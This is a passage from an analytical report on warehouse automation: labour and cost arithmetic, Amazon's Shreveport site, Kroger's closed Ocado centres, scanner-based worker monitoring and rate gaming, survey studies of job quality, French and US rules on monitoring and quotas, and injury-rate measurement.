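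Comparing shifts with many overrides to shifts with few would be misleading. Managers intervene most when something is going wrong, so output could be lower when overrides are common even if the overrides helped. Amazon's planners argued that they could not measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations. They had a point, because nobody can observe the result of a move that never happened, but enforcing all the recommendations would leave no overrides to compare them with.

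Amazon could enforce the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and let managers decide on the others. It would need to compare labour hours, output and late packages for the whole building, since extra packers may leave too few pickers. If managers' requests to switch enforcement off are granted mainly on bad days, the hours that remain under enforcement will look better than they should. A fair comparison would therefore count every shift chosen for enforcement as enforced, even if enforcement was later switched off.

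## From faster tasks to cheaper orders

Faster picking or better staffing makes orders cheaper only if the whole warehouse spends less per order. The saving is usually much smaller than the gain at the workstation, and the machines that produce that gain cost money even on days when they are used little.

### Why the gain shrinks

Suppose picking takes half of a site's labour hours and becomes 2.5 times as fast. For every 100 hours the site used before, picking now takes 20 instead of 50, while everything else still takes 50. The total falls by 30%, to 70 hours. If a task takes a share s of the hours and becomes m times as fast, then:

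hours per order, relative to before = 1 − s + s/m

Even instant picking would save only 50% of the original 100 hours. A second speedup would also save less than the first, because picking now takes only 20 of the remaining 70 hours. Making picking 2.5 times as fast again would save 12 hours, or 17% of the 70.

*The Apotheosis of Point of Sale Data* (Phenomenal World, 2026) estimates a similar effect at Amazon's same-day sites, which are smaller buildings that stock only the 100,000 to 150,000 fastest-selling products in an area. In the newest ones, about 30% of the staff stow and pick, and about 14% sort parcels. The estimate assumes that robots carrying pods tripled the efficiency of stowing and picking, and that automatic sorting cut the number of sorters by 20%. On these assumptions, for every 100 people there now, a manual site with the same sales would have needed 90 stowers and pickers,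 17.5 sorters and the same 56 others, or about 164 in all. The estimated reduction is therefore two thirds for stowers and pickers, but 39% for the whole workforce.

The inputs are rough. The tripling comes from a journalist's book about Amazon, the staff shares come from anonymous reports, and the 20% comes from delivery stations, which are a different kind of site. The calculation also leaves the other 56 jobs unchanged, but Amazon expects its most automated sites to need 30% more people in reliability, maintenance and engineering. If that work took 5 of the original 100 hours in the first example, it would now take 6.5, and the saving would be 28.5% instead of 30%.

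Bottlenecks can take away much more of the gain. Suppose the pickers could supply 1,000 orders an hour and the packers could handle 1,200. If picking became 2.5 times as fast, the pickers could supply 2,500, but the site would ship only 1,200, a gain of 20%. To get the rest of the benefit, the manager has to schedule fewer pickers or move some to packing.

Breakdowns matter more when machines depend on one another. *Inside Amazon's massive robot rollout* (Del Rey, 2024) describes reporters having to wait during a 2024 visit to a large Amazon warehouse near Nashville because a robotic system was down. Amazon's newer site in Shreveport, Louisiana, combines eight robotic systems. If an order had to pass through eight systems in a row, each working 98% of the time and failing independently, all eight would be working only 85% of the time. A real site should lose less time than this, because goods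 waiting between systems keep the later ones busy for a while after an earlier one stops.

### What an order costs

A simple formula combines labour with the cost of the machines:

cost per order = wage × labour hours per order + (annual capital cost + annual upkeep) / orders per year

The annual capital cost spreads the price of the equipment, with interest, over its working life. The number of orders per year is the system's capacity multiplied by its utilisation, the share of that capacity the site uses. The formula leaves out rent, packaging and delivery.

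In an invented example, an order takes six minutes of labour by hand, which costs $3.00 at $30 an hour, including benefits. Automation cuts the labour cost by 30%, to $2.10. The equipment costs $30 million, lasts ten years and can handle 10 million orders a year. Spread over those ten years at 8% interest, the purchase costs about $4.5 million a year, and upkeep adds $1.5 million. The payback period in the table is the price of the equipment divided by the yearly saving in labour costs after upkeep.

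| Utilisation | Equipment and upkeep per order | Total cost per order | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.60 | $2.70 | 4 years |
| 80% | $0.75 | $2.85 | 5.3 years |
| 66% | $0.90 | $3.00 | 6.8 years |
| 50% | $1.19 | $3.29 | 10 years |

The same machines, with the same effect on labour, save 10% at full capacity and lose almost 10% at half capacity. They break even at 66% of capacity. A payback period can hide this difference because it usually ignores interest. The payback periods at 80% and 66% of capacity are only a year and a half apart, but the investment is sound at 80% and barely covers its costs at 66%.

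Seasonal sales make high utilisation difficult. Suppose December brings twice as many orders as any other month, and the retailer buys a system large enough for December. Utilisation over the year is then only 54%, and the average order costs $3.20, compared with $3.00 by hand. If the retailer buys a system half that size for half the price, it runs at full capacity all year, and people handle December's extra orders. The average cost falls to $2.72. Temporary workers may be slower, but even if each extra order cost $6.00, the average would be $2.95.

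### Amazon's Shreveport centre

Shreveport opened in October 2024 and was the first Amazon site with robots at every main stage of the work. It has five floors and more than 3 million square feet, and its Sequoia system can hold more than 30 million items.

Amazon has given two 25% figures for its new generation of sites, one a reported result and the other a target. It said it had already cut processing times by up to 25%, which is the company's own measurement and a maximum with no stated baseline. It also said it aimed to improve its cost to serve at Shreveport by 25% during peak seasons.

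Shorter processing times do not necessarily save labour. If an order spends four hours in a building and people handle it for six minutes, removing an hour of waiting cuts the processing time by 25% but leaves the labour cost the same. The customer may get the parcel sooner, which is still valuable to Amazon.

By 2025, Shreveport had cut processing costs by 25% during peak periods, according to a Morgan Stanley report cited by the property-data company CoStar. The figure exactly matches Amazon's target. Amazon may have met the target, but the bank may also have taken the figure from the company, and CoStar does not explain how it was calculated. The figure also covers only the busiest periods, when fixed costs are spread over the most orders, so the average saving over a year is probably smaller.

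Amazon planned to employ 2,500 people at the site once it was fully running. When the state first announced the project, it expected more than 1,000 jobs and a $200 million capital investment, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Gov. Edwards Announces New Amazon Robotics Facility In Shreveport*. These figures are plans, and labour per order can't be calculated from them without the number of orders.

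Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that it was "still relatively early days" but that the company planned to use the new robots at other sites, including existing buildings. Those conversions may be less profitable than Shreveport because the old buildings were laid out for other equipment and probably lose output during the work.

### What companies say about payback

In 2025, a logistics laboratory at MIT and Mecalux, a company that sells warehouse equipment and software, surveyed more than 2,000 professionals in 21 countries. Their report, *2025人工智能在仓储领域的现状* (2025) ("The state of AI in warehousing in 2025"), gives a typical payback period of two to three years.

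That is a survey answer about AI and machine learning, much of which is software for tasks such as forecasting demand. The survey had no separate question about each technology's payback. Matthias Winkenbach, who directs the MIT laboratory, said in Automated Warehouse's *Mecalux, MIT study shows warehouse automation expands the workforce* that robotics typically takes longer to pay for itself. Companies with larger and more automated networks reported payback periods closer to three to five years. In the invented example, only a system running at more than about 83% of capacity would pay for itself within five years. Software can pay for itself much sooner because it needs little equipment.

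Even the longer figure may be optimistic. Respondents reported on their own companies' projects, and managers may remember the successful ones best. Their other answers may also be generous, since 57.5% rated their organisations' automation as advanced or full. Only 10.5% gave cost reduction as the main goal of their investment, compared with 47.9% for efficiency and 31.1% for innovation, so many may never have calculated the saving per order.

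### Kroger's automated centres

Kroger, an American supermarket chain with about 2,700 stores, planned to build 20 automated centres with Ocado's grid robots. It completed only eight, according to Food Trade News' *Kroger Reports E-commerce Uptick Amidst Impairments* (2025). In November 2025, it announced that it would close three of them, in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida. It also dropped plans for a centre in Charlotte, North Carolina.

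In Kroger's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), the interim chief executive, Ron Sargent, said the three centres had not met operational and financial expectations. The company recorded a $2.6 billion charge for the closures and the performance of its automated network. The charge is an actual entry in its accounts, but it measures the investment's lost value rather than how well the robots worked.

Kroger's payments to Ocado show how expensive unused capacity can be. Ocado's *Update on Kroger Partnership* (2025) estimated that closing the three sites would reduce its fee revenue by about $50 million in the 2026 financial year, and that it would receive more than $250 million in compensation. Kroger therefore had to pay about five years' fees to stop using the sites. In a second statement, in December, Ocado put the final payment at $350 million, including compensation for Charlotte, and said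 it mainly replaced future capacity fees.

The fees averaged about $17 million a year for each site. Before labour, that would be about $4 an order if a site shipped 4 million orders a year, or $17 if it shipped 1 million. These volumes are only illustrations, because Kroger has not said in these statements how many orders the closed sites shipped. But the company kept automation in areas with denser demand, which suggests that low volume was part of the problem. Other retailers also took a long time to fill their buildings. Ocado's first centres outside Britain approached their design capacity only in 2025, according to its *Half Year Results 2025* (2025).

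Delivery was also part of the problem, because a large central warehouse can make picking cheaper and still lose money if its vans have to drive too far. Sargent argued that stores are closer to customers, so orders from them arrive faster and cost less to deliver, as Transport Topics reported in *Kroger Closes 3 Automated Fulfillment Centers*. The number of Kroger orders delivered within two hours grew by more than 30% in a year.

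The warehouse saving can be small compared with the cost of Amazon's fastest deliveries. Phenomenal World reports that for one- and three-hour orders, Amazon typically offers drivers $27 to $30 to deliver one or two packages. That is at least $13.50 a package, whereas automation in the invented example saves 90 cents of labour. Speed also makes picking less efficient. A worker at one same-day site said that the person assigned to these orders picked two to ten packages every half hour, compared with about 100 an hour for normal orders in the same aisles.

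Kroger forecast that the closures and more delivery from stores would add about $400 million to its online operating profit in 2026. *Kroger Q3 2026* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that adjusted online sales in the third quarter of 2026 were 16% higher than a year earlier and that their profitability had improved. These results are consistent with the forecast, but they do not show how much Kroger gained from having fewer robots, because it changed its delivery partners at the same time as its warehouses.

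Kroger kept five automated centres and ordered more capacity for the one in Detroit, which Ocado expected to exceed its original design by 50%. But another centre, in Phoenix, will open two years later than planned, according to Quilter's *Ocado results highlight just how challenging a year it has been* (2026). Sobeys, a Canadian grocer, has also closed its Ocado centre in Calgary.

### Mixed or fully automated

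In *Warehouse and Logistics Automation Works Better with Human Partners*, the Harvard Business Review article that reported the 8.3% gain from letting pickers lead robots, De Koster and Roy (2024) also argued that mixed systems are often more efficient, flexible and cost-effective than full automation.

Part of their argument is about capital. Robots in a confined space eventually get in one another's way, and the researchers found that a system that needs many robots to reach its target output becomes "prohibitively expensive". Companies can introduce mixed systems in stages, which makes the investment easier to justify where robots are expensive to import. They can also add people for the peak season and have them take over by hand when a machine fails. The December example supports this part of the argument, because the cheapest option combined a smaller system with manual work.

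De Koster and Roy also believe that automation brings a single jump in performance, while people keep finding small ways to do the work better. A manager at the logistics company CEVA told them he would prefer a 1% improvement every month to a single jump of 20%. Monthly gains of 1% would overtake the jump after 19 months, and total output would catch up after about three years. This assumes people keep finding improvements at the same rate, which becomes harder once they have made the obvious ones.

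The 8.3% result gives this claim little support. Both arrangements in the experiment used people and robots, so it did not test either against full automation. The article also blurs the distinction between mixed and fully robotised systems by listing Kiva and AutoStore as fully robotised, although people commonly pick the items at their stations.

Ocado's experience suggests that highly automated sites can keep improving too. Productivity in the British centres it operates rose by 8.1% in the first half of 2025, and the share of items that robots picked at its Luton site rose from 30% at the end of 2024 to about 40%. A year later, Ocado's *Half Year Results 2026* (2026) reported that its British retail business was handling 11% more items per hour. These rates are not far below the 12.7% a year that a 1% monthly gain produces. The figures are Ocado's own, and part of the gain may come from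 volume, since orders also rose by 13%.

People are responsible for much of that improvement, but they do not have to be pickers. According to Ocado (2018), its second robotic grocery warehouse took three weeks to reach a throughput that had taken the first 32 weeks. Engineers and managers had presumably learned from the first site. De Koster and Roy's argument is stronger for small improvements that only someone doing the job would notice.

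The case for full automation is strongest when volume is steady and goods are uniform. Suppose the retailer in the invented example could buy a nearly fully automated system that cut labour to 72 seconds an order. The system would cost $90 million, plus $4.5 million a year in upkeep. At full capacity, an order would cost $2.39, compared with $2.70 in the partly automated site. The nearly fully automated system would be cheaper whenever utilisation was above 80%.

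Product variety quickly weakens the case for near-full automation. If awkward items added an average of 36 seconds of human work to each order, the nearly fully automated site would have to run at almost 100% of capacity, rather than 80%, to break even with the partly automated one. Few retailers could keep a system that busy all year. Amazon's same-day sites carry a narrower range of products than its large centres, but they still employed an average of about 400 people each in 2024.

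Ocado's British retail business comes closer to the favourable case, because people buy groceries every week and its order volume is high. Its warehouse costs, including labour, were 5.7% of sales in the first half of 2026, though this figure may not include everything the business pays for the equipment. Its success is evidence for a high degree of automation, but not for a warehouse without people, because robots do only part of the picking.

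A company that stores goods for other businesses has a further reason to limit automation. Komar Distribution Services uses robots for storage and sorting but has no interest in full automation, because robots accept only certain sizes and shapes of goods, its vice president of sales told Issue Number One. Machines that suit its current goods might not suit the next client's, and the company would still be paying for them.

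## Pace, monitoring and control over the work

The scanners that track stock through a warehouse also record how fast each person works. Managers use these records to set a pace and find people who fall behind it. Robots also affect the pace because they determine when the next item arrives and how far a worker can move from one spot.

### From scans to a rate

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes how Amazon's fulfilment centres track work using barcodes on every item, shelf, container and worker's badge. Workers scan their badges to log in to a handheld scanner or a workstation, and each later scan records who handled which item, where and when. The software measures how many items a worker completes per hour, which staff call the "rate", and the time between scans. If a gap lasts too long, the system logs it as "time off task". Workers say the limit is somewhere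 between two and five minutes.

The French data protection authority, CNIL, found similar measures in Amazon's French warehouses. According to CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), one indicator flagged any scanner idle for ten minutes or more, and another flagged interruptions of one to ten minutes. A third, called "Stow Machine Gun", signalled an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, on the principle that very fast scanning leads to mistakes. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* reports that supervisors could also see the time of each scan, the worker's latest error and the number of items scanned in the last hour.

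The same scans can produce different rates, depending on which minutes count. In a hypothetical hour, a picker scans 210 items, waits six minutes for late pods and spends four minutes going to the toilet. Over the full hour, the rate is 210. Leaving out the wait for pods raises it to 233, and leaving out both interruptions raises it to 252. The picker would miss a quota of 230 only if the full hour counted.

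Scheduled breaks can also raise the pace workers have to keep. One worker told Cheon and Erickson that the 15-minute break counted against the rate. If the quota is 200 items an hour over five hours, a picker who takes that break has to pick 1,000 items in four and three-quarter hours, or about 211 an hour.

A scan log shows that work stopped but not why. A conveyor may have jammed, or the scanner may have logged the worker out. Managers therefore ask for an explanation, then either clear the record or give a warning, which they can escalate. One worker said that more than two hours of time off task meant instant dismissal. Jobs such as training colleagues or restocking stations produce few scans, so the people doing them appear idle unless somebody enters a code by hand.

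Managers also use the numbers for less drastic purposes. In France, Amazon used them to spot people who needed help, move staff between tasks, assess each worker every week and plan training. A low number can lead to either coaching or discipline, so a worker may not know which to expect when a manager comes over.

In online forums, American Amazon workers mentioned a standard of more than 200 items an hour for new pickers (less than 18 seconds per item) and 420 in peak season (about 8.6 seconds per item). These are workers' accounts from 2020 to 2022, not standards that Amazon has published.

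### Machine, quota and penalty

Pressure to work fast can come from the machine that delivers the goods, from the quota or from the penalty for missing it. The earlier station formula helps to separate the first two. If a worker takes k items from each pod and waits g seconds between pods, a quota leaves this much time to find and handle each item:

seconds per item = 3600 / quota − g / k

With 1.5 items per pod and a six-second gap between pods, a quota of 250 items an hour leaves 10.4 seconds to handle each item. The worker in the earlier example needs nine, so the quota is manageable. If congestion doubles the gap to 12 seconds, only 6.4 seconds remain, and the worker misses the quota while spending more time standing still. If better software cuts the gap to three seconds, the worker has 12.4 seconds per item. Faster robots shorten the pauses but make a fixed quota easier to meet, which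 helps the worker only if the manager doesn't raise the quota.

The penalty can raise the pace even if the quota stays the same. Suppose a worker's rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 5%. If she averages 250 items an hour, she will miss a quota of 250 on about half of all days. To miss it on only one day in 40, she has to average about 277. If the manager looks at her average over 20 shifts instead, she needs to average only 256 to have the same one-in-40 chance of missing the quota, assuming that good and bad days occur independently. Judging people by the day rather than the month therefore makes a cautious worker go 8% faster.

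How strictly Amazon applied its quotas seems to have depended on the manager. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees said that even 99.6% of the required rate counted as underperformance if the manager saw no excuse for it. Others said that a good relationship with managers helped keep their records accurate. Cheon and Erickson conclude that managers were the main source of unpredictability for these workers, which is the reverse of what earlier research found among ride-hailing drivers.

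### Carts, conveyors and robots at one retailer

Kowalski (2025), in *Unfulfilled*, comes closest to isolating the effect of the technology. He surveyed hourly workers at 16 fulfilment centres of an American online retailer that he calls Sigma. Five sites used hand-pulled carts, six used conveyors and five used robots, usually both AMRs and goods-to-person robots. All the sites handled the same products and had the same job roles and procedures. Neither productivity standards nor actual productivity differed significantly between the three technologies, so a higher quota is unlikely to explain why workers at the robotic sites rated their jobs differently.

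Workers at a third of the sites took the survey in late 2022, and those at the rest took it in mid-2023. Between 52% and 58% of workers responded, depending on the technology, and Kowalski analysed 1,506 complete responses. The survey did not cover temporary staff, about a tenth of the workforce, and he left out anyone hired within the previous two weeks.

No measure of job quality was significantly better at robotic sites than at cart sites, and several were worse. The table gives the simple averages, then the difference after Kowalski adjusted for pay, hours, tenure, department, gender, ethnicity, age, survey date and whether the site was trying out a committee of workers and managers. The adjusted differences are converted back to the original scales.

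| Measure | Scale | Carts | Robots | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say over decisions | 1 to 5 | 3.47 | 3.26 | −0.26 |
| Variety and learning | 1 to 5 | 3.83 | 3.73 | −0.24 |
| Job security | 1 to 5 | 3.78 | 3.58 | −0.28 |
| Support from co-workers | 0 to 5 | 3.09 | 3.14 | −0.24 |
| Job satisfaction | 0 to 10 | 6.84 | 6.94 | −0.62 |
| Likely to look for a new job | 1 to 5 | 2.60 | 2.60 | +0.32 |
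| Alienation | 0 to 5 | 1.67 | 1.66 | +0.30 |

The first three differences also appear in the simple averages. The other four appear only after the adjustment, and satisfaction was slightly higher at the robotic sites before it. Adjusting is reasonable because, for example, the robotic sites had older staff, and older workers tended to be more satisfied. But with only five sites in each group, those four results depend heavily on the adjustment being right. The evidence linking robots to less autonomy and less security is therefore stronger than the evidence linking them to lower satisfaction.

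Robots took over hauling carts that can weigh hundreds of pounds when loaded, yet workers at robotic sites did not report lower physical demands. One reason may be that workers were asked whether they had enough energy after work for the things they wanted or needed to do. A worker who no longer pulls a cart but repeats the same few movements all day might give the same answer as before.

Kowalski attributes the disappointing results mainly to the way the robots guide the work. A worker can start and stop the robot but can't choose its route, and has to wait for it before beginning the next task. The robots show workers their productivity in real time. Workers also have less chance to talk, because they must stay in an area that others can't enter. Working with robots is easier to start but leaves less to learn. According to an employee who wrote training materials, a new picker could start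 working with robots after an hour of instruction, while the other methods took several weeks.

Conveyors, an older form of automation, had much the same drawbacks as the robots at Sigma, and none of the differences between conveyor and robotic sites was significant. Some of the changes also affected people who never used the robots. Workers at the robotic sites who used the robots directly reported less say over decisions and more alienation than their colleagues in other roles, but also lower psychological demands. Job security and support from co-workers were about the same in both groups.

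Workers at goods-to-person stations reported higher physical demands, less support, less job security and more alienation than those who worked with AMRs. Their job satisfaction was almost one point lower on the ten-point scale, although that difference is less certain. Kowalski points out that AMRs let people move around the building, while those at goods-to-person stations can move only a few feet. This is compatible with the laboratory finding that pickers were more productive when they led the robot, although nobody at Sigma tested having pickers lead.

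Kowalski found little sign that Sigma had put robots into sites that already had worse jobs. Robotic sites did not differ significantly from the others in size or headcount. Only 34% of respondents at robotic sites had worked there before the robots arrived, and excluding them did not change his conclusions. He still describes the results as correlations, since differences in management style or local labour markets could have contributed, and surveys of the same sites before and after the robots arrived would have been better evidence.

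### How workers game the numbers

Cheon and Erickson studied how Amazon workers deal with their performance metrics. One of the researchers followed three online communities of workers from September 2020 and interviewed 16 people from 16 fulfilment centres in 12 states. All had started in the lowest grade, and none was a manager. The interviewees described "tricks", most of which exploited the difference between what people do and what the scanner records.

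Some workers use tricks to raise their rate. A picker whose next items are far apart can log out for five minutes, until the system gives that route to somebody else, and then log back in for a better one. A stower with ten copies of a book can scan a copy and then the shelf, ten times in a row, and put all ten away together. One worker printed the barcodes of items and locations and scanned them in one place instead of walking to each location. Workers who can choose which items to handle first start with something like a large batch of chocolate bars, to build up a high rate before handling a few bulky items such as popcorn machines.

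Workers also find ways to get more rest. Opening a menu on the workstation screen stops the count of time since the last scan, so people do it before going to the toilet. Workers at neighbouring stations scan an item for each other every few minutes. The system measures a break from the last scan before it to the first scan after it, so workers prepare an item before they leave and only have to scan it when they return. The stations have no chairs, and some people sit on cases of water.

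Cheon and Erickson explain why people put effort into this using the idea of a "work game" from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory in the 1970s. Burawoy noticed that he and his colleagues competed to beat their quotas, partly because winning made tedious work more bearable. They felt in control, and the company got more output. The researchers see most of the Amazon tricks in a similar way, because a worker who gets around the scanner to keep up a high rate is resisting the system while accepting its goal. They distinguish this from resting where managers won't notice, and from outright refusal, such as clocking in with a fake location or hiding in the toilets.

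The comparison with Burawoy's factory is imperfect because his colleagues did produce more, whereas several of the Amazon tricks only move work around or change how it looks. A picker who logs out to avoid a slow route leaves it to a colleague, and the warehouse still has the same items to pick. Scanning ten books in quick succession can also cause errors in the stock records if the worker miscounts. An alert like Stow Machine Gun could catch this trick, which suggests that Amazon has practical reasons to watch for speed as well as slowness.

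One worker said that managers manipulated the figures too, editing time records to hide hours and make their own output per hour look better. Amazon's internal documents mentioned the same practice in connection with its staffing software. A quota based on such records could be too high for anyone to meet honestly.

Sixteen interviews can show that a trick exists but not how common it is. The interviewees also came from communities where people go to get advice and to complain, and 13 of them were in their twenties. The researchers had no access to the warehouses and chose not to seek it through a partnership with Amazon, because they expected that would restrict what they could publish.

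### Lighter and narrower work in Europe

Research in Europe covers a wider range of warehouses, including many outside e-commerce. The Humans in Digital Logistics project studied how digital technology affects warehouse jobs in four countries. In Belgium, Poland and the UK, *Humans in Digitalised Logistics* (Zanoni, Alberti and Miszczyński, 2025) found that robots and conveyors made heavy tasks lighter but jobs narrower and more repetitive. Software that continuously allocated tasks also let managers monitor performance closely, which added to stress. Workers no longer had to coordinate with one another, so they talked less and felt more isolated.

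Lee and Hassel (2026), in *Improving Working Conditions in German Warehouse Logistics*, reach a more mixed verdict. They interviewed 48 workers, managers and members of works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees in German workplaces. Interviewees also described lighter work, monotony and stress, but Lee and Hassel argue that the effects depend on how an employer introduces and uses the technology. For example, an employer can use better forecasts to spread working hours more sensibly or to call people in at short notice.

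Deskilling helps some workers by making jobs easier to get. In one large German warehouse the staff came from 40 countries, and many sites have no common language. Scanners can show instructions in several languages or replace them with numbers and colours, so a newcomer can start work without much German. Deskilled jobs may also be harder to progress from, although Lee and Hassel found that pickers often became shift or team leaders.

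German data protection law limits the tracking of individuals, at least in theory. A works council member told the researchers that the warehouse's software was not supposed to measure individual performance, but managers could still see the data and might use it implicitly when deciding whether to keep someone on a short-term contract. If so, banning formal quotas would remove only part of the pressure, because workers who can lose their jobs without a stated reason would still have to guess how fast they need to work.

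Workers had little say in the technology. Only about 10% of German warehouses have a works council, and those councils usually hear about an investment after managers have decided what to buy. One representative said this conflicts with the law, which calls for early and comprehensive involvement. Leaving workers out may also hurt employers. A manager recalled that robots, software and employees worked badly together for the first few months, and Lee and Hassel think workers could have pointed out some bottlenecks beforehand.

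They also blame short contracts between warehouse operators and their clients, which now typically last two to four years instead of eight to ten. An operator that may lose the site in three years has little reason to redesign jobs or train people. Carefully planned automation may therefore be rarer in contract warehouses than at companies like Amazon that run their own, although owning the site does not guarantee workers a say.

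### Favourable answers and missing workers

A survey for the robot manufacturer Exotec found much more positive views. *Nearly Half of Warehouse Workers Receive Raises Because of Warehouse Automation* (2025) reports that 63% of workers had higher job satisfaction with automation than in manual operations, 69% found automated tasks more enjoyable, and 59% felt less physical strain. Four in five said they did not oppose automated warehouses once they had experience of them. A research firm conducted the survey online between 18 August and 1 September 2025, with 400 adults who worked on the floor of American warehouses.

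Exotec sells warehouse robots, so it had an interest in getting favourable answers and in choosing which ones to publicise. A random sample of 400 would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, so sampling error alone would be very unlikely to explain the 63% majority. The choice of respondents and the wording of the questions could affect the result much more. The press release does not include the number of respondents who had done the same job both with and without robots, and those who had would have been relying on memory to compare their present job with the earlier one.

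Some results are also less one-sided than the headline suggests. Exotec reports that workers with automation were more than three times as likely to stay longer in a job as to leave early, but the figures were 36% and 11%, so about half gave neither answer. Automated warehouses attracted 37% of workers and put off 13%, and the other half apparently didn't mind either way.

Exotec's results do not directly contradict Kowalski's, because Exotec asked people what they thought of automation, while Kowalski asked them about their jobs and compared the answers across sites. A worker can be glad that a robot does the hauling and still have less say over the work than a colleague who uses a cart. Exotec's respondents agree with the workers in the European interviews about physical strain. The Alibaba pickers who thought an algorithm assigned their tasks more fairly than a person are another reason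 not to assume that workers dislike all technology that directs them.

These studies all have trouble reaching people who have left. Suppose a site hires 100 people and 40 of them dislike working at a robotic station. Within a year, 20 of those 40 quit, along with 10 of the other 60. A survey of the remaining 70 would find that 29% dislike the work, although 40% of the original group disliked it. If people at a cart site quit for reasons unrelated to the carts, comparing surveys from the two sites would make the robots look better than they were.

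Kowalski's sample may have this problem. Sigma had high turnover among new hires, and in his adjusted results, workers at robotic sites were more inclined to leave. If those workers did leave, he may have underestimated the difference. On the other hand, more than 40% of the workers did not respond, and those with complaints may have been more willing to take part. Many of the people Cheon and Erickson approached refused because they suspected a connection with Amazon, had signed confidentiality agreements or were too tired to talk.

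Temporary workers are missing too, and they may be under the most pressure because they are the easiest to dismiss. They made up a tenth of the workforce at Sigma, but experts interviewed by Lee and Hassel estimated that around half of the staff in German warehouses are non-permanent. A works council representative in Germany said that half the workforce turned over within two and a half years. Official figures suggest that such high turnover is not typical of permanent staff. About 16% of employees leave the warehousing sector each year, compared with 14% for the average German sector and 64% for agency work.

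### France's limits on monitoring

On 27 December 2023, France's data protection regulator, CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million. CNIL accepted that the company needed scanner data in real time to manage orders and help workers, but considered the indicators for idle time and fast scanning illegal under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, because they monitored workers too closely. The fast-scanning alert tracked storage work to the nearest second, and the idle-time indicators could force workers to justify even very short interruptions. CNIL also objected that Amazon kept all the data and indicators on every worker for 31 days, when weekly totals would have been enough for assessment and training. Smaller parts of the case concerned video surveillance and a failure to inform temporary workers properly.

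Amazon said it measured idle time to find problems in the flow of goods, not to control a worker's every movement. But it promised to switch off the alert for fast scanning and raise the idle-time threshold from 10 to 30 minutes, SecurityWeek reported.

Two years later, on 23 December 2025, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, overturned a large part of the decision. ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a digest of European court rulings, reports that the court found the indicators lawful because they neither exceeded what the company's legitimate interests required nor intruded excessively on workers' privacy and conditions. But the court found that keeping them all for 31 days, whatever their purpose, broke the rule that an organisation should hold no more personal data than it needs. It cut the fine to €15 million.

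PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports that the court held that the alert for fast scanning did not impose a speed on anyone, since it only pointed to possible errors. The court also found that the idle-time indicator appeared only after ten consecutive minutes and did not affect legally guaranteed breaks. It said the third indicator covered only the time just before and after scheduled breaks, whereas CNIL had described it as covering any interruption of one to ten minutes, which would be much more intrusive. The two bodies therefore seem to have disagreed about what the indicator recorded as well as whether it was legal.

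Under the ruling, Amazon may still use these measures in France if it can justify how long it keeps the results. CNIL inspected the warehouses in November 2019, so the case concerns the system as it worked then. The court did not decide how fast a company may require people to work.

### American quota laws

Several US states regulate warehouse quotas. The first such law, California's AB 701, took effect in January 2022 and applies to employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. It counts a required speed or amount of work as a quota only if workers can be punished for falling short.

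Employers in California have to give each worker a written description of every quota and of what may happen if they miss it. They can't enforce a quota that prevents people from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. The time allowed for using the toilet has to include the walk there and back, which can be long in a building of a million square feet. A worker who thinks a quota has broken these rules can ask for a copy of it and for 90 days of their own speed records. If the employer punishes someone within 90 days of such a request or a complaint, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

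New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act, in force since June 2023, has similar rules. It also lets workers request combined speed figures for colleagues who do similar work, which would help a worker show that a quota is unrealistic for everyone. Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed comparable laws. None of these laws limits how quickly a machine may deliver the next item if the worker faces no penalty for falling behind.

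The best-known enforcement case is in California. In June 2024 the state's Labor Commissioner announced fines of $5.9 million against Amazon, $100 for each of 59,017 violations at warehouses in Moreno Valley and Redlands. The violations were failures to give workers written notice of their quotas, so the case did not address whether the pace was too fast. Amazon appealed and said that it had no fixed quotas and judged individuals over a long period relative to the whole site's performance.

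The commissioner replied that comparing workers with their peers was the kind of system the law was meant to prevent. Under such a system, a worker can fall short without slowing down. If managers always coach the slowest 5%, someone will be in that group however fast everyone works, and each person who speeds up to escape it raises the standard for the rest. An employer would also struggle to put the required number in writing, because nobody knows it until the worker's colleagues have finished their shifts.

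## Injuries: which kinds fall and which rise

Robots take over much of the walking and carrying in a warehouse and leave people with faster, more repetitive work. A study of 141 Amazon centres found that the robotic ones had fewer injuries that kept people off work, but many more that put them on lighter duties. Other reports seem to contradict this finding, partly because they count injuries differently.

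### From an accident to a rate

American employers log work injuries on a form designed by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. A report on warehouse and delivery work by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, includes a copy of the form. An injury belongs in the log if it needs medical treatment beyond first aid or stops the worker from doing their normal job. The log also shows what happened to the worker afterwards, and analysts differ on which injuries they count as serious.

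| What happened to the worker | Name here | Union and press reports | Amazon's published rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed at least one day | Severe | Serious | Recordable and lost-time |
| Lighter or different duties, no missed day | Non-severe | Serious | Recordable |
| Medical treatment, then back to the normal job | Non-severe | Not serious | Recordable |
| First aid only | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |

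Every warehouse with 20 or more employees has to send its yearly totals to OSHA, which publishes them. The usual rate is:

injury rate = injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

The injury rate is the number of injuries per 200,000 hours worked, the total for 100 full-time workers at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. A site with 72 injuries in 2.4 million hours has a rate of 6.

Calculating injury rates from hours worked matters because many warehouse employees work part-time or for only part of the year. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) counts 39,062 injuries at Amazon's American warehouses and delivery sites in 2024. Those sites had 819,757 employees on average, who together worked the hours of 649,293 full-time workers. The rate was therefore 6.0 injuries per 100 full-time workers, while dividing by headcount would give 4.8 per 100 employees.

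An injury rate based on hours worked does not reflect output. If a robotic site ships twice as many orders per hour worked, its injury rate could rise by 50% while injuries per order fall by 25%. Fewer people would be injured for the same number of orders, but each worker there would face a higher risk.

### Less carrying, more reaching

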